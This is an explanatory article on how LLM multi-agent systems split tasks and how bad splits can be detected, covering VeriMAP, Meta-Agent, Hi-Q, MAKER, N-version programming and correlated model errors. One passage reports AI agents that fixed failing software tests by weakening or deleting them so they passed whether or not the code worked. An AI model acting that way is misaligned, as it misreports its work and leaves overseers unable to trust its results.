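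| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 32.0 | 41.2 |

Splitting without checks sharply lowered scores on GSM8K, where even GPT-4o-mini scored 90% on its own. Adding the tests more than made up for this loss, but on Olympiads the full VeriMAP system did barely better than GPT-4.1 alone. When OpenAI's o3 did the splitting, VeriMAP beat the single model on Olympiads by 68.4% to 58.6%, but with Claude Sonnet 4 as the splitter, it lost on MultiHopRAG by 64.6% to 84.4%.

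The version without second attempts removes both the retries and the new plans, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from replacing a bad split. Xu and colleagues also didn't separately measure how often the tests detected a bad split.

The VeriMAP paper reports that the rate of wrong results passing every test was 6.4% on GSM8K and 55.4% on Olympiads. If these are shares of all tasks, almost every wrong answer on those two benchmarks passed, since VeriMAP's overall error rates were 6.4% and 58.8%. The tests did better on programming, where 23% of results on BigCodeBench-Hard were wrong but passed, against an overall error rate of 59.5%.

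The task in one Olympiads problem is to determine whether some number x is never a solution of (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0, whatever the value of a. The solver rearranged the equation into a formula for a, found that the denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, and gave both as answers. But substituting x = −2 into the original equation gives 0 = 0, so −2 is a solution for every a. Substituting x = 2 gives 16 = 0, so 2 is the only correct answer. The generic checker received only the rearranged formula and accepted −2. VeriMAP's plan also passed the original equation to a later step, where a Python test caught the mistake.

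### Meta-Agent: three kinds of failure

VeriMAP writes a new plan whenever a subtask keeps failing, whatever the reason. *Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) first tries to find where the error began. It splits a task among specialized agents, specifies what each must receive and produce, and checks every output before passing it on. If an output fails, an LLM classifies the failure as local, upstream or structural.

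Xu and Tai illustrate this with a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list differ by less than a threshold. An analyst agent lists the requirements, a second chooses a method, a third writes the code and a fourth checks it. The code might wrongly count a difference exactly equal to the threshold.

| Failure | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Local | The analyst specified "less than", but the coder ignored it. | The coder tries again with feedback. |
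| Upstream | The analyst never specified "less than". | The analyst tries again, and then the coder. |
| Structural | No agent in the plan could plausibly fix the problem. | The system re-splits the affected part of the task. |

In the bridge question, a miscalculated deck strength would be a local failure. If the deck engineer calculated correctly from someone else's wrong measurement, the failure would be upstream. Neglecting the riverbed would be a structural failure, because neither the two engineers nor the surveyor were assigned to examine it. Re-splitting only for structural failures saves work, but if a structural failure is classified as local, a solver will repeat a subtask that was wrong from the start.

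The system also checks each agent against its specification before work begins. In one mathematics example, an agent that was supposed to classify problems had instructions to solve them instead. The checker rejected it three times in a row, and the rewrites never fully removed the error.

With GPT-4o-mini, Meta-Agent averaged 82.7% on six benchmarks of programming, mathematics and reading comprehension, compared with 80.3% for AFlow, an earlier system that designs agent workflows automatically. Most of the difference came from competition mathematics (69.6% against 56.2%), though AFlow did better on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. These are single runs, and the AFlow figures come from the AFlow paper.

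Xu and Tai tested individual components only on DROP, a benchmark of questions that require counting or arithmetic on a passage. The score fell by 7.1 points when they removed the checks made before work begins, and by 3.5 when they removed planning. They did not remove the three-way classification or measure its accuracy, so the results do not show whether the system can distinguish a bad split from a bad answer.

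### When every part passes

A test on one part can show at most that the solver did that subtask correctly. A split that omits the foundations also omits any test of them. A distorted subtask is likely to come with a distorted test, because the same splitter writes both. For example, a splitter who forgets "next month" will test whether the piers hold at low water. Passing all these tests makes the whole answer right only if the subtasks together imply it, which is the condition for a sound split.

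*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an omission of this kind. The coding agent Kimi Code had to rebuild a software package and assigned five sub-agents to its parsers, utilities, documentation, examples and a mock client, but assigned none to the core module. One sub-agent reported that the missing code made end-to-end testing impossible, but the finished package still passed none of the official tests. Such cases were fairly rare. In 1,062 runs by three coding agents, the researchers found 804 coordination failures, of which 16 involved work that no agent owned and 213 involved agents writing to the same files or workspace at once.

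A final test also needs time. In another of their cases, Kimi Code had 40 minutes for the whole task and gave 20 sub-agents the commands of a program for processing genetic sequences. It then waited for all of them to finish, assuming each could take up to two hours. Time ran out before the planned final tests. Some commands were missing, and the program passed 92 of 440 official tests.

Testing the whole also requires some standard of correctness. A programmer can run the finished code on inputs with known outputs, and a mathematician can put a solution back into the equation. The town could drive increasingly heavy trucks across the bridge, but at low water this would reveal little about how the bridge would hold up in a flood. Without a good standard, a system may learn to satisfy a poor one. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes AI agents that repaired failing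 software tests, sometimes by weakening what a test checked or deleting the test, so that the tests passed whether or not the software worked.

### Was it the split or a solver?

Suppose the town's method approves a bridge that is known to have collapsed. An engineer may have overestimated the deck's strength, or the split may have left out the foundations. The checker can distinguish these explanations by replacing the solvers' results with correct ones. If correct figures for the deck, piers and road still lead to approval, the split is at fault, because a sound split can't turn correct results into a wrong answer. If they lead to rejection, at least one solver made a mistake, but the split may still omit something that didn't matter for this bridge.

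Sometimes more than one correction would have prevented the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses counterfactuals to look for the decisive step, and notes that several steps in one run can qualify. For the Mars Climate Orbiter, converting the units in either the file or the navigation software would have corrected the path. The board could blame the file only because a written specification set the unit it should use. The assignment was right, but the people who wrote the software that produced the file didn't follow it.

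Correct results for every part are seldom available, so systems rely on indirect signs such as repeated failure. Three failures in a row are stronger evidence that a subtask is unsolvable if the failures are independent. Suppose 10% of subtasks are unsolvable, and a solver fails 30% of its attempts at the rest. If those failures are independent, the solver fails a solvable subtask three times in a row only 2.7% of the time, so three failures mean an 80% chance that the subtask is unsolvable. But if the solver always fails on the same 30% of solvable subtasks and always succeeds on the others, the chance is only 27%, the same as after one failure. In that case, trying a different solver would be more informative than a third attempt by the same one.

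Xu and colleagues ran into this problem when they used VeriMAP's records to train a better splitter. They had labeled plans as bad when a run failed, but recognized that solvers' random errors had caused some of those failures. They therefore had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of good and bad plans, and discarded the pairs with no important difference.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) proposes a rule for runs that get stuck in a loop: the planner is at fault if it repeats the same instruction despite error messages, and the solver is at fault if it still fails after the planner makes valid changes. Someone still has to judge whether the changes were valid. A splitter who keeps rewording a request for a nonexistent load test may seem to be adapting, but no engineer can fulfill it. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing a model's planning score with its success in carrying out tasks, since good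 plans with poor results suggest a problem with execution. This comparison helps diagnose a system's general weakness but doesn't explain a single failure.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well LLMs can find the cause of a failed run. Experts marked the agent and the step responsible in 220 failed runs from three agent systems. The best automated method, which could read a run's complete record and repeat parts of the run, identified the right agent 67% of the time and the right step 33% of the time. Without the correct answer to the task, those rates fell to 61% and 28%.

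The experts attributed between 18% and 29% of failures to agents that plan or coordinate, depending on the system. These figures include errors other than bad splits, such as choosing the wrong agent for a job. They also leave out some bad splits, because the experts blamed a later checker if it was supposed to catch the error and could still have prevented the failure.

Early errors were the hardest to trace in one of the systems, Microsoft's Magentic-One. A version of the method that used only the record, without rerunning anything, found the right step in 52% of runs that went wrong in their last third. It did so in only 8% of runs that went wrong in their first third, when the system splits the task. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad split may have no visible effect until later work fails.

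## What does a second, independent split reveal?

An independent re-split gives a checker something to compare with the first split. If one split includes the foundations and the other doesn't, the checker can notice the difference without knowing the right answer or anything about rivers.

Suppose Ana split the town's question into the deck, the piers and the width of the road. The town then asks Ben to split the same question without showing him Ana's work. He lists the deck, the piers and the foundations, and notes that all three must hold in flood season.

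### Three things to compare

| What the checker compares | If the splits agree | If they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Both may be right, or both may contain an error that leads to the same answer. | At least one answer is wrong, because of a bad split or a solver's mistake. |
| Lists of subtasks | Both splitters thought of the same parts, and may both have missed another. | One split may have an omission, the other may have a needless part, or the two may divide the same work differently. |
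| Assumptions | Both splitters read the question the same way, or took the same fact for granted. | One may have distorted the question or relied on something false. |

Comparing final answers takes the most work, since solvers have to complete both splits. The answers can also agree for unrelated reasons. Ana's split rejects the truck because its rear axle is too heavy for the deck, while Ben's might reject it because the river has undermined the foundations. Both answers are "no", so comparing them does not reveal that Ana's split omits the foundations. The town might then move the load to a truck with more axles and send it across.

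The checker can compare the lists before any solver starts. The foundations appear only on Ben's list, so Ana missed them. The road width appears only on Ana's, but Ben's list may be fine without it if equally wide trucks already cross every day. Some differences are only in wording. A splitter who lists "everything below the deck" has covered both the piers and the foundations.

Two lists can also match even though their subtasks differ. Ana and Ben both include the piers, but Ana means their condition at low water and Ben means their condition in flood. A checker who compares only the headings will miss this difference, so each splitter has to write down the conditions, units and sources behind each subtask, along with the rule for combining the answers. If both splits take the steel's quality from the same old drawing, the listed sources will reveal this dependence, which matching answers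 would hide.

When splits disagree, asking a few more splitters and going with the majority works badly for omissions, because one person who notices a real danger is right however many others overlooked it. Suppose the town hires three splitters, each with an independent 30% chance of thinking of the foundations. The chance that at least one does is 66%, but the chance that at least two do is only 22%. A town that investigates every item on any list is about three times as likely to catch the problem as one that keeps only the items most splitters named. It will also follow up some needless items, but it can't use a vote to separate those from the items that matter.

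### Estimating what both splitters missed

The overlap between two lists gives a rough estimate of how many items are missing from both. Suppose Ana and Ben take on a larger question, whether the town should replace the bridge. Ana lists 12 considerations and Ben lists 10, with 8 on both lists, so together they have found 14.

Ben found 8 of Ana's 12, or two-thirds. If he also found two-thirds of all the considerations that matter, his 10 items are two-thirds of the total:

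estimated total = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

So about one consideration is probably missing from both lists.

Biologists call this method capture–recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later see how many of the animals in a second catch carry a mark. In 1992 Eick and colleagues used it to estimate how many defects remained in a software design after reviewers had inspected it, an idea that several other groups then developed, according to *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models*. The estimate is only as good as its assumptions:

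- **Ana and Ben find things independently, and no consideration is much harder to notice than the others.** Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If there are five more considerations that neither Ana nor Ben would ever think of, their lists stay the same and the estimate is still 15, but the true total is 20.
- **The checker matches the items correctly.** If two of the eight shared items are worded so differently that the checker counts them as separate, the estimated total rises to 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The number apparently missing rises from one to four.
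- **Every item belongs on the list.** If three of the items that only Ana listed are irrelevant, the estimate should be 9 × 10 / 8 = 11.25. The two lists already contain 11 relevant items, so almost nothing is missing.

Chance also matters when lists are this short. The standard error of the estimate is about 1.2, so these lists could be missing nothing or as many as three considerations. If the lists have nothing in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

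In *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods*, Vander Wiel and Votta (1993) pointed out that the methods' assumptions, made for wildlife, do not fit software design reviews, and used simulations to study what happens when those assumptions fail.

### N-fold inspection

Some of the best evidence on what independent teams miss comes from inspections of software requirements documents, which set out what a program must do before anyone writes it. In *N-Fold Inspection* (1990), Martin and Tsai proposed having several teams inspect the same document separately, then having a moderator combine their reports and remove duplicates.

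*A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) describes an experiment in which Schneider, Tsai and Martin planted 99 faults in a document and gave it to nine teams of three students (*An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, 1992). The average team found 35% of the faults. All nine together found 78%, missing 22 faults, and no fault appeared in every team's report. The inspections took 324 person-hours in total.

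In *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi obtained similar results with much shorter documents, one describing a costume shop management program and the other a missile launcher. The planted faults included missing functions, such as an inventory system with no way to update the inventory, which resemble omissions in a split. For the costume shop, a single team of senior students found 39% of the faults on average, and seven teams together found 83%. In one of these experiments, most faults were each found by fewer than half of the teams, so a majority vote would have thrown them out.

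First-year students did worse. A single team found 20% to 23% of the faults, and seven or eight teams together found about 60%. More time did not appear to help the seniors, who found about as many faults in 20 minutes as in 40. Kantorowitz and colleagues concluded that expertise limits the share of faults teams can find, to about 80% for the seniors and 60% for the first-year students, and that adding teams with the same expertise can't raise that limit.

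In their model of these results, the faults are ordered from easiest to hardest. One team has a 90% chance of finding the easiest fault, and that chance falls linearly to zero at the ceiling, beyond which nobody finds anything. The model implies that capture–recapture could badly underestimate the number of faults. With 100 faults and two teams of seniors, each team would find about 36, and about 22 of those would be found by both. Together they would have found 50, and the formula would give a total of 60, so they would conclude that about 10 faults were left instead of 50. This happens even though the model treats the teams as independent, because both teams tend to find the easy faults.

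These experiments counted only planted faults, so they don't show how much time a moderator would spend on false alarms. The teams also criticized an existing document, and a splitter starting without one may overlook different things.

### Two routes to the same number

When the answer is a quantity, the checker can directly compare the figures from two splits. Suppose the town wants to know how many loaded trucks cross the bridge each year. Ana divides the 75,000 tonnes that the local quarry ships by 30 tonnes per truck and gets 2,500. Ben multiplies a roadside count of 20 trucks a day by 250 working days and gets 5,000.

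Averaging gives 3,750, which is wrong if the roadside count included empty trucks returning. In that case, there were 2,500 loaded crossings and 5,000 crossings in all. The town would find this out only by asking why one figure was twice the other. Averaging is useful when both splits estimate the right quantity and their errors are random, because some of the errors cancel.

Research on human estimates gives some reason to try more than one split. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reported in 1994 that breaking an estimate into factors and multiplying them improved accuracy for very large, uncertain quantities but often reduced it for others. In a 2001 handbook chapter, MacGregor advised using several decompositions when it is unclear which one suits the problem.

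### Hi-Q: a vote among splits

In *Hi-Q*, Kim, Park and Han (2026) directly tested several splits of the same question with an LLM. Their system answers questions that require facts from several documents, such as when a battle began in the birthplace of the musician who performed *III*. The system first searches for an answer to the whole question. If the passages it finds are not enough, it splits the question into two parts, the second of which depends on the first. It can split each part again, up to four levels deep.

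Before anyone works on the parts of a question, an LLM judges whether answering them in order would recover the question's full meaning, with nothing added, left out or put in the wrong order. If not, it rewrites the parts once. If the new version also fails, the system stops splitting that branch.

The check rewrote 15% to 19% of splits, depending on the question set, but had little effect on the final answers. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that take two to four steps, removing the check lowered the average F1 score from 57.2 to 56.5. F1 measures how well the words of an answer match the reference answer, from 0 to 100. The loss was 0.6 points for two-step questions, 0.8 for three-step and 1.0 for four-step. This fits the idea that an early mistake does more harm in a longer chain, but differences this small could be partly due to chance.

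In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues had the system produce up to three splits of the whole question, each built around a different intermediate fact. The system worked through each split separately and chose the final answer by majority vote, with an LLM judge breaking ties. They tested this with GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 MuSiQue questions, with a search over about 139,000 passages.

| Splits of the whole question | Exactly correct answers | F1 | Cost per question |
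|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.4% | 50.6 | 1.0× |
| 2 | 38.3% | 51.4 | 1.8× |
| 3 | 39.0% | 52.2 | 2.6× |

Using three splits gave 16 more exactly correct answers per 1,000 questions, at 2.6 times the cost. Kim and colleagues call the gains modest and kept a single split as their standard setting. They think early splitting errors rarely reach the final answer in their system. The system usually finds no answer in the documents for a badly chosen part, so it splits that part further instead of passing on a wrong result. The coverage check catches some other errors.

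That explanation is plausible, but it's also possible that the splits shared mistakes no vote could remove, because the same model wrote them all. Many wrong answers probably also came from failed searches or misread passages, which a different split may not fix. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to check whether the majority outvoted a correct answer on the questions where the splits disagreed. The experiment compared only final answers, so it doesn't show what comparing the lists or assumptions would have found.

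### MAKER: a vote within one split

Voting can work very well when the split is already right. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them without an error.

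MAKER treats each move as a separate subtask. It asks an LLM for the same move repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is independent and correct with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and no voting, a million correct moves in a row are practically impossible. Requiring a three-vote lead reduces the error rate to about one in a million per move, which gives roughly a 34% chance of completing the puzzle. A four-vote lead raises that chance to about 99%.

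Meyerson and colleagues assume that the steps are already defined and leave the question of how to find a good split to other research. Voting only selects an answer to each subtask as written. If the subtask is wrong, more votes make the system more likely to return an answer to the wrong question. Suppose the town asks engineers whether the piers can carry the truck, without mentioning the flood, and only 10% of them (p = 0.1) give the answer that is right for flood season. If an answer needs a lead of four votes to win, that one wins about once in 6,600 tries. Voting can never fix an omitted subtask, because nobody votes on it.

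### Comparing with an unsplit answer

Another option is to ask one solver to answer the whole question directly. That solver sees the words "next month", so its answer may disagree with the result of a split that dropped them.

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared direct and split answers from nine LLMs on 1,433 factual questions, which the models had to answer from memory. For the direct answer, a model saw only the question. For one kind of split answer, it received a list of smaller questions and answered them in a single response.

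When GPT-5.1's direct and split answers to a MuSiQue question disagreed, the direct answer was wrong 75% of the time. Flagging these disagreements caught 59% of its wrong direct answers. Asking the same question seven times and flagging it when no answer appeared at least four times caught only 5%. Repetition worked much better with a stricter threshold. In tests on four other models, Madhwal and colleagues got the best results by requiring six or seven matching answers, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro this detected errors slightly better than comparing direct and split answers did.

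When GPT-5.1's split and direct answers disagreed, the disagreement did not show which to trust. Across all the question sets, both answers were wrong in 67% of disagreements, only the split answer was right in 15%, and only the direct answer in 18%. For this reason, Madhwal and colleagues have the model reply "I don't know" when its answers conflict. Where a wrong answer could have serious consequences, a person can investigate the conflict.

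These figures do not measure how well the comparison detects bad splits, because the researchers had checked every split by hand. The disagreements came from mistakes in the models' knowledge or in how they carried out the steps. For example, when asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite National Park. Given a sound split, it identified the state as California but then named the wrong building.

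In a side test, Madhwal and colleagues had the model Qwen2.5-72B write its own splits and judged 17 of 120 to be invalid. They did not test whether a direct answer would have exposed those 17. It might for short factual questions, which one solver can attempt whole. Kim and colleagues found that splitting every question, including those their system could answer directly, reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 60.7% to 57.3% in a sample of 300. For a problem too large for any one solver, a direct answer may be little more than a guess, so a disagreement with it would be weak evidence against the split.

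## How often do independent splitters make the same mistake?

Suppose every question a town asks has one part that a splitter might leave out, and Ana and Ben each leave it out 13% of the time. The share of questions where both leave it out is usually higher than 1.7% (13% times 13%), even if the two never speak, because some parts are harder to think of than others.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how much higher. They were studying N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification and the computer uses the majority's output. The argument applies equally to splitters:

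1. Take one question, x. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen splitter gets it wrong.
2. Choose two splitters separately. On that question, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)².
3. Average over all the questions that come up, writing E for the average. One splitter fails with probability E[θ], and both fail with probability E[θ²].
4. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between questions, equals E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives:

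P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the rate at which both splitters would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless every question is equally hard, so in practice two splitters fail together more often than that.

In Ana and Ben's case, suppose that 90% of questions are easy, with θ = 0.05, and 10% contain a trap like the riverbed, with θ = 0.85. One splitter fails 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 13% of the time. Two splitters both fail 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.85² = 7.5% of the time.

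| Number of splitters | Chance that all fail, if failures were independent | Actual chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 6.2% |
| 10 | about 1 in 700 million | 2.0% |

Adding a second splitter removes almost half of the failures, but adding a third removes few of the rest. If Ana misses something, the question has a 65% chance of containing a trap, which raises Ben's chance of missing it too from 13% to 57%.

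Voting does worse, with the majority of three splitters wrong 10.0% of the time and the majority of five wrong 9.8%. Adding more voters pushes the error rate back up towards 10%, because most splitters are wrong about the traps. Eckhardt and Lee showed that this can happen whenever there are inputs that more than half of the population gets wrong.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how much difficulty varies in real programming, so they used invented figures. In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran a large experiment, which they reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities worked separately from one specification to write programs that decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program had passed 200 tests, Knight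 and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, even though they were on opposite sides of the country.

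One shared fault closely resembles an omission in a split. The programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, and some did this by measuring the angle at one of the points. That angle is 180 degrees if the point lies between the other two, and 0 degrees if it lies at one end. More than one student forgot the 0-degree case. Knight and Leveson attributed the fault to an incomplete analysis of the cases, not to the specification.

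Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the findings. They argued that the programs were casual classroom work with too little testing, that the short specification left little room for variety, and that their own stricter experiments at UCLA had found few shared faults. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, and that UCLA's longer specifications left less room for variety because they prescribed algorithms. The UCLA group had also counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent, even though programs can fail on the same input because of different faults.

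The strongest support for Knight and Leveson comes from a later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs. The team used a process close to UCLA's, one of the critics took part, and they reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson. Knight and Leveson did not claim that redundancy was useless. In their experiment, voting groups of three programs failed on 0.004% of inputs, far less often than single programs, though the rate would have been about 0.0001% if the programs had failed independently.

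In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. The most common mistake, which many programs made, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The first circle is much larger than the second when the points are nearly in a line. Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 per million to 131.

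### Shared errors among language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often LLMs give the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random picks among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Shared training may not explain all of this agreement, because a tempting wrong option can attract anyone who doesn't know the answer.

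After adjusting for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed on errors 2 to 7 percentage points more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Their measure of similarity is 0 when two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and rises as they agree more.

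Similarity between models can also bias the comparison of two splits. Goel and colleagues had nine LLM judges mark answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). An LLM choosing between two splits might likewise favor the one with an omission it would have made itself.

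The problem persists in newer models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, but the gap is another reason to investigate disagreements instead of settling them by vote.

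Asking the same model again is the easiest way to get a second opinion. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, analyzed public records of GPT-4.1 answering the same questions 50 times per run. On a set of hard science questions, the most common answer was wrong in 42% to 60% of runs, depending on the batch. If every question had been equally hard for the model, that figure would have been below 1% in three of the four batches and about 9% in the other.

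Zhang and colleagues then simulated a model that answers independently each time but leans towards particular wrong answers on each question. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement among GPT-4.1's answers in the wrong runs, and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. For five open models, it reproduced practically all the agreement on both sets. Eckhardt and Lee's model describes the same pattern, in which attempts at any one question are independent but most attempts at some questions fail. If θ is either 0 or 1 for every question, a second attempt by the same model adds nothing.

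These figures are for answers or programs, not splits, which could overlap less or more. A splitter can distort a question in many more ways than a multiple-choice question has wrong options, so two splitters may be less likely to make the same distortion. Omissions could overlap more, because two wrong answers escape a comparison only if they are the same, while any two lists that leave out the same part match on that point. Researchers could measure this by having many splitters divide questions whose necessary parts are known and counting how often each part is missing. This would give a value of θ for each part, which they could use to calculate how much a second splitter helps.

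### Making splits differ

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both splitters come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions made by deliberately different methods. If a question defeats method A with probability θ_A and method B with probability θ_B, then:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

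The last term, the covariance, is positive when the same questions tend to be hard for both methods. If the questions that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the methods fail together less often than independence predicts.

Suppose Ben switches to a new method that also has θ = 0.85 on 10% of questions and 0.05 on the rest. If his hard questions are the same as Ana's, both fail 7.5% of the time, as before. If half of them are the same, this falls to 4.3%, and if none are, to about 1%. A less reliable splitter can also be a better partner for Ana. A splitter with a 20% chance of failing on every question would fail together with Ana only 2.6% of the time.

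The most evidence supports using a different model. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt, one of which asked for an unconventional solution. They then simulated majority votes among three programs and calculated how much of the improvement expected if failures were independent each vote achieved.

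| What varied | Share of the expected gain when it was the same for all three programs | Share when it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most, while the prompt made little difference. The gain also depended on which models were paired. The least similar pair achieved 59% of the expected gain, but no combination was more reliable than the best single model. Even programs that failed on different inputs often had the same underlying fault. For one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 patterns of failure, and most of these came from one mistaken approach.

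Ron and colleagues also found that using a different agent system helps only a little. Among pairs of programs from the same system in which both had failed at least once, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs. Among such pairs from different systems, 87 of 158 (55%) did.

A town could also require a different first cut. Ana might start from the parts of the bridge, while Ben has to start from the ways a bridge can collapse, which would lead him to floods early. This is close to the idea of Littlewood and Miller, who treat a method as a sequence of decisions and show that forcing different decisions makes different behavior likely. The evidence from LLMs is thin. Hi-Q's splits around different intermediate facts brought only a small gain, and the request for unconventional programs did little, though it let the model decide what to change. Neither experiment both required a particular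 first cut and counted the omissions it prevented.

Different background material might help for a similar reason. If Ana works from the design drawings and Ben from the river's flood records, an error in the drawings is less likely to mislead both. None of the experiments above varied the material. Knight and Leveson let their students consult any references they liked, reasoning that separate companies might also use the same books.

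A human splitter may differ more from an LLM than a second LLM would. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite earlier work in which LLMs' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's responses did. But in the interceptor experiments, both the students and the AI agents made errors when comparing angles with limited precision. Four students compared the angles' cosines instead, and some of the agents' programs compared the complementary angles. Neither experiment measured how often a person and a model fail on the same input.

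Keeping splitters apart also has a drawback. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used separately developed software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between software and systems engineers. That communication is an important defense against errors in the requirements. The town makes the same trade-off if it keeps Ben from asking what the truck is for or when it will cross.

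## Does a reviewer of the whole problem see what a split left out?

A whole-problem reviewer, who judges a split against the original question, can start from Ana's list instead of dividing the question from scratch as Ben did. This saves work, but a list of sensible parts looks complete, so the reviewer may stop thinking about what else could bring down a bridge.

### The car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein measured this effect in *Fault Trees* (1978), using the example of a car that fails to start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. The full tree for the car had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

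College students estimated how many of every 100 failures to start a car came from each branch. Ninety-three students saw the full tree, and two groups of 29 and 26 saw trees with three of the named branches missing. All the students were told that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. Taking a branch off a diagram doesn't change how often cars break down, so students with a short tree should have moved the missing branches' share to "all other problems".

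They moved only a small part of it. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report the share of failures that each group assigned to "all other problems" and the results for professional mechanics.

| Who judged | Missing branches | Share with the full tree | Correct share with the short tree | Actual share with the short tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
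| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

In the first row, the missing branches accounted for 39 percentage points, and the students moved about 6 of them, or 16%. Most of the rest went to the branches still shown. For example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. The students in the second row moved 28% of what they should have.

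The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics accounted for 41% of the missing share, compared with 16% for students with the same short tree. The mechanics still missed most of it, though, and the 41% figure is imprecise because the two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics.

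In a second study, people who saw short trees also rated starting failures from all causes combined as less likely. A town with a short list of dangers might likewise think its bridge is safer than it is.

These figures are probability estimates. A student who gives 14% to "all other problems" might still name the ignition system if asked what is missing. The experiment therefore shows how complete a short list looks, which matters most when a reviewer approves a split after a quick read. It doesn't show how many omissions a deliberate search would find.

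### Why short lists look complete

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of causes whose branch is missing. They may think of a cause but file it under a branch that remains, as when someone counts a corroded starter cable as a battery problem. Or they may assume that a credible diagram already includes everything important. They found that failing to think of causes was a broad problem and that overlapping categories added to it, but credibility explained none of the effect. If this carries over to splits, reviewers need help thinking of what could be missing, and telling them to distrust the splitter will do little good.

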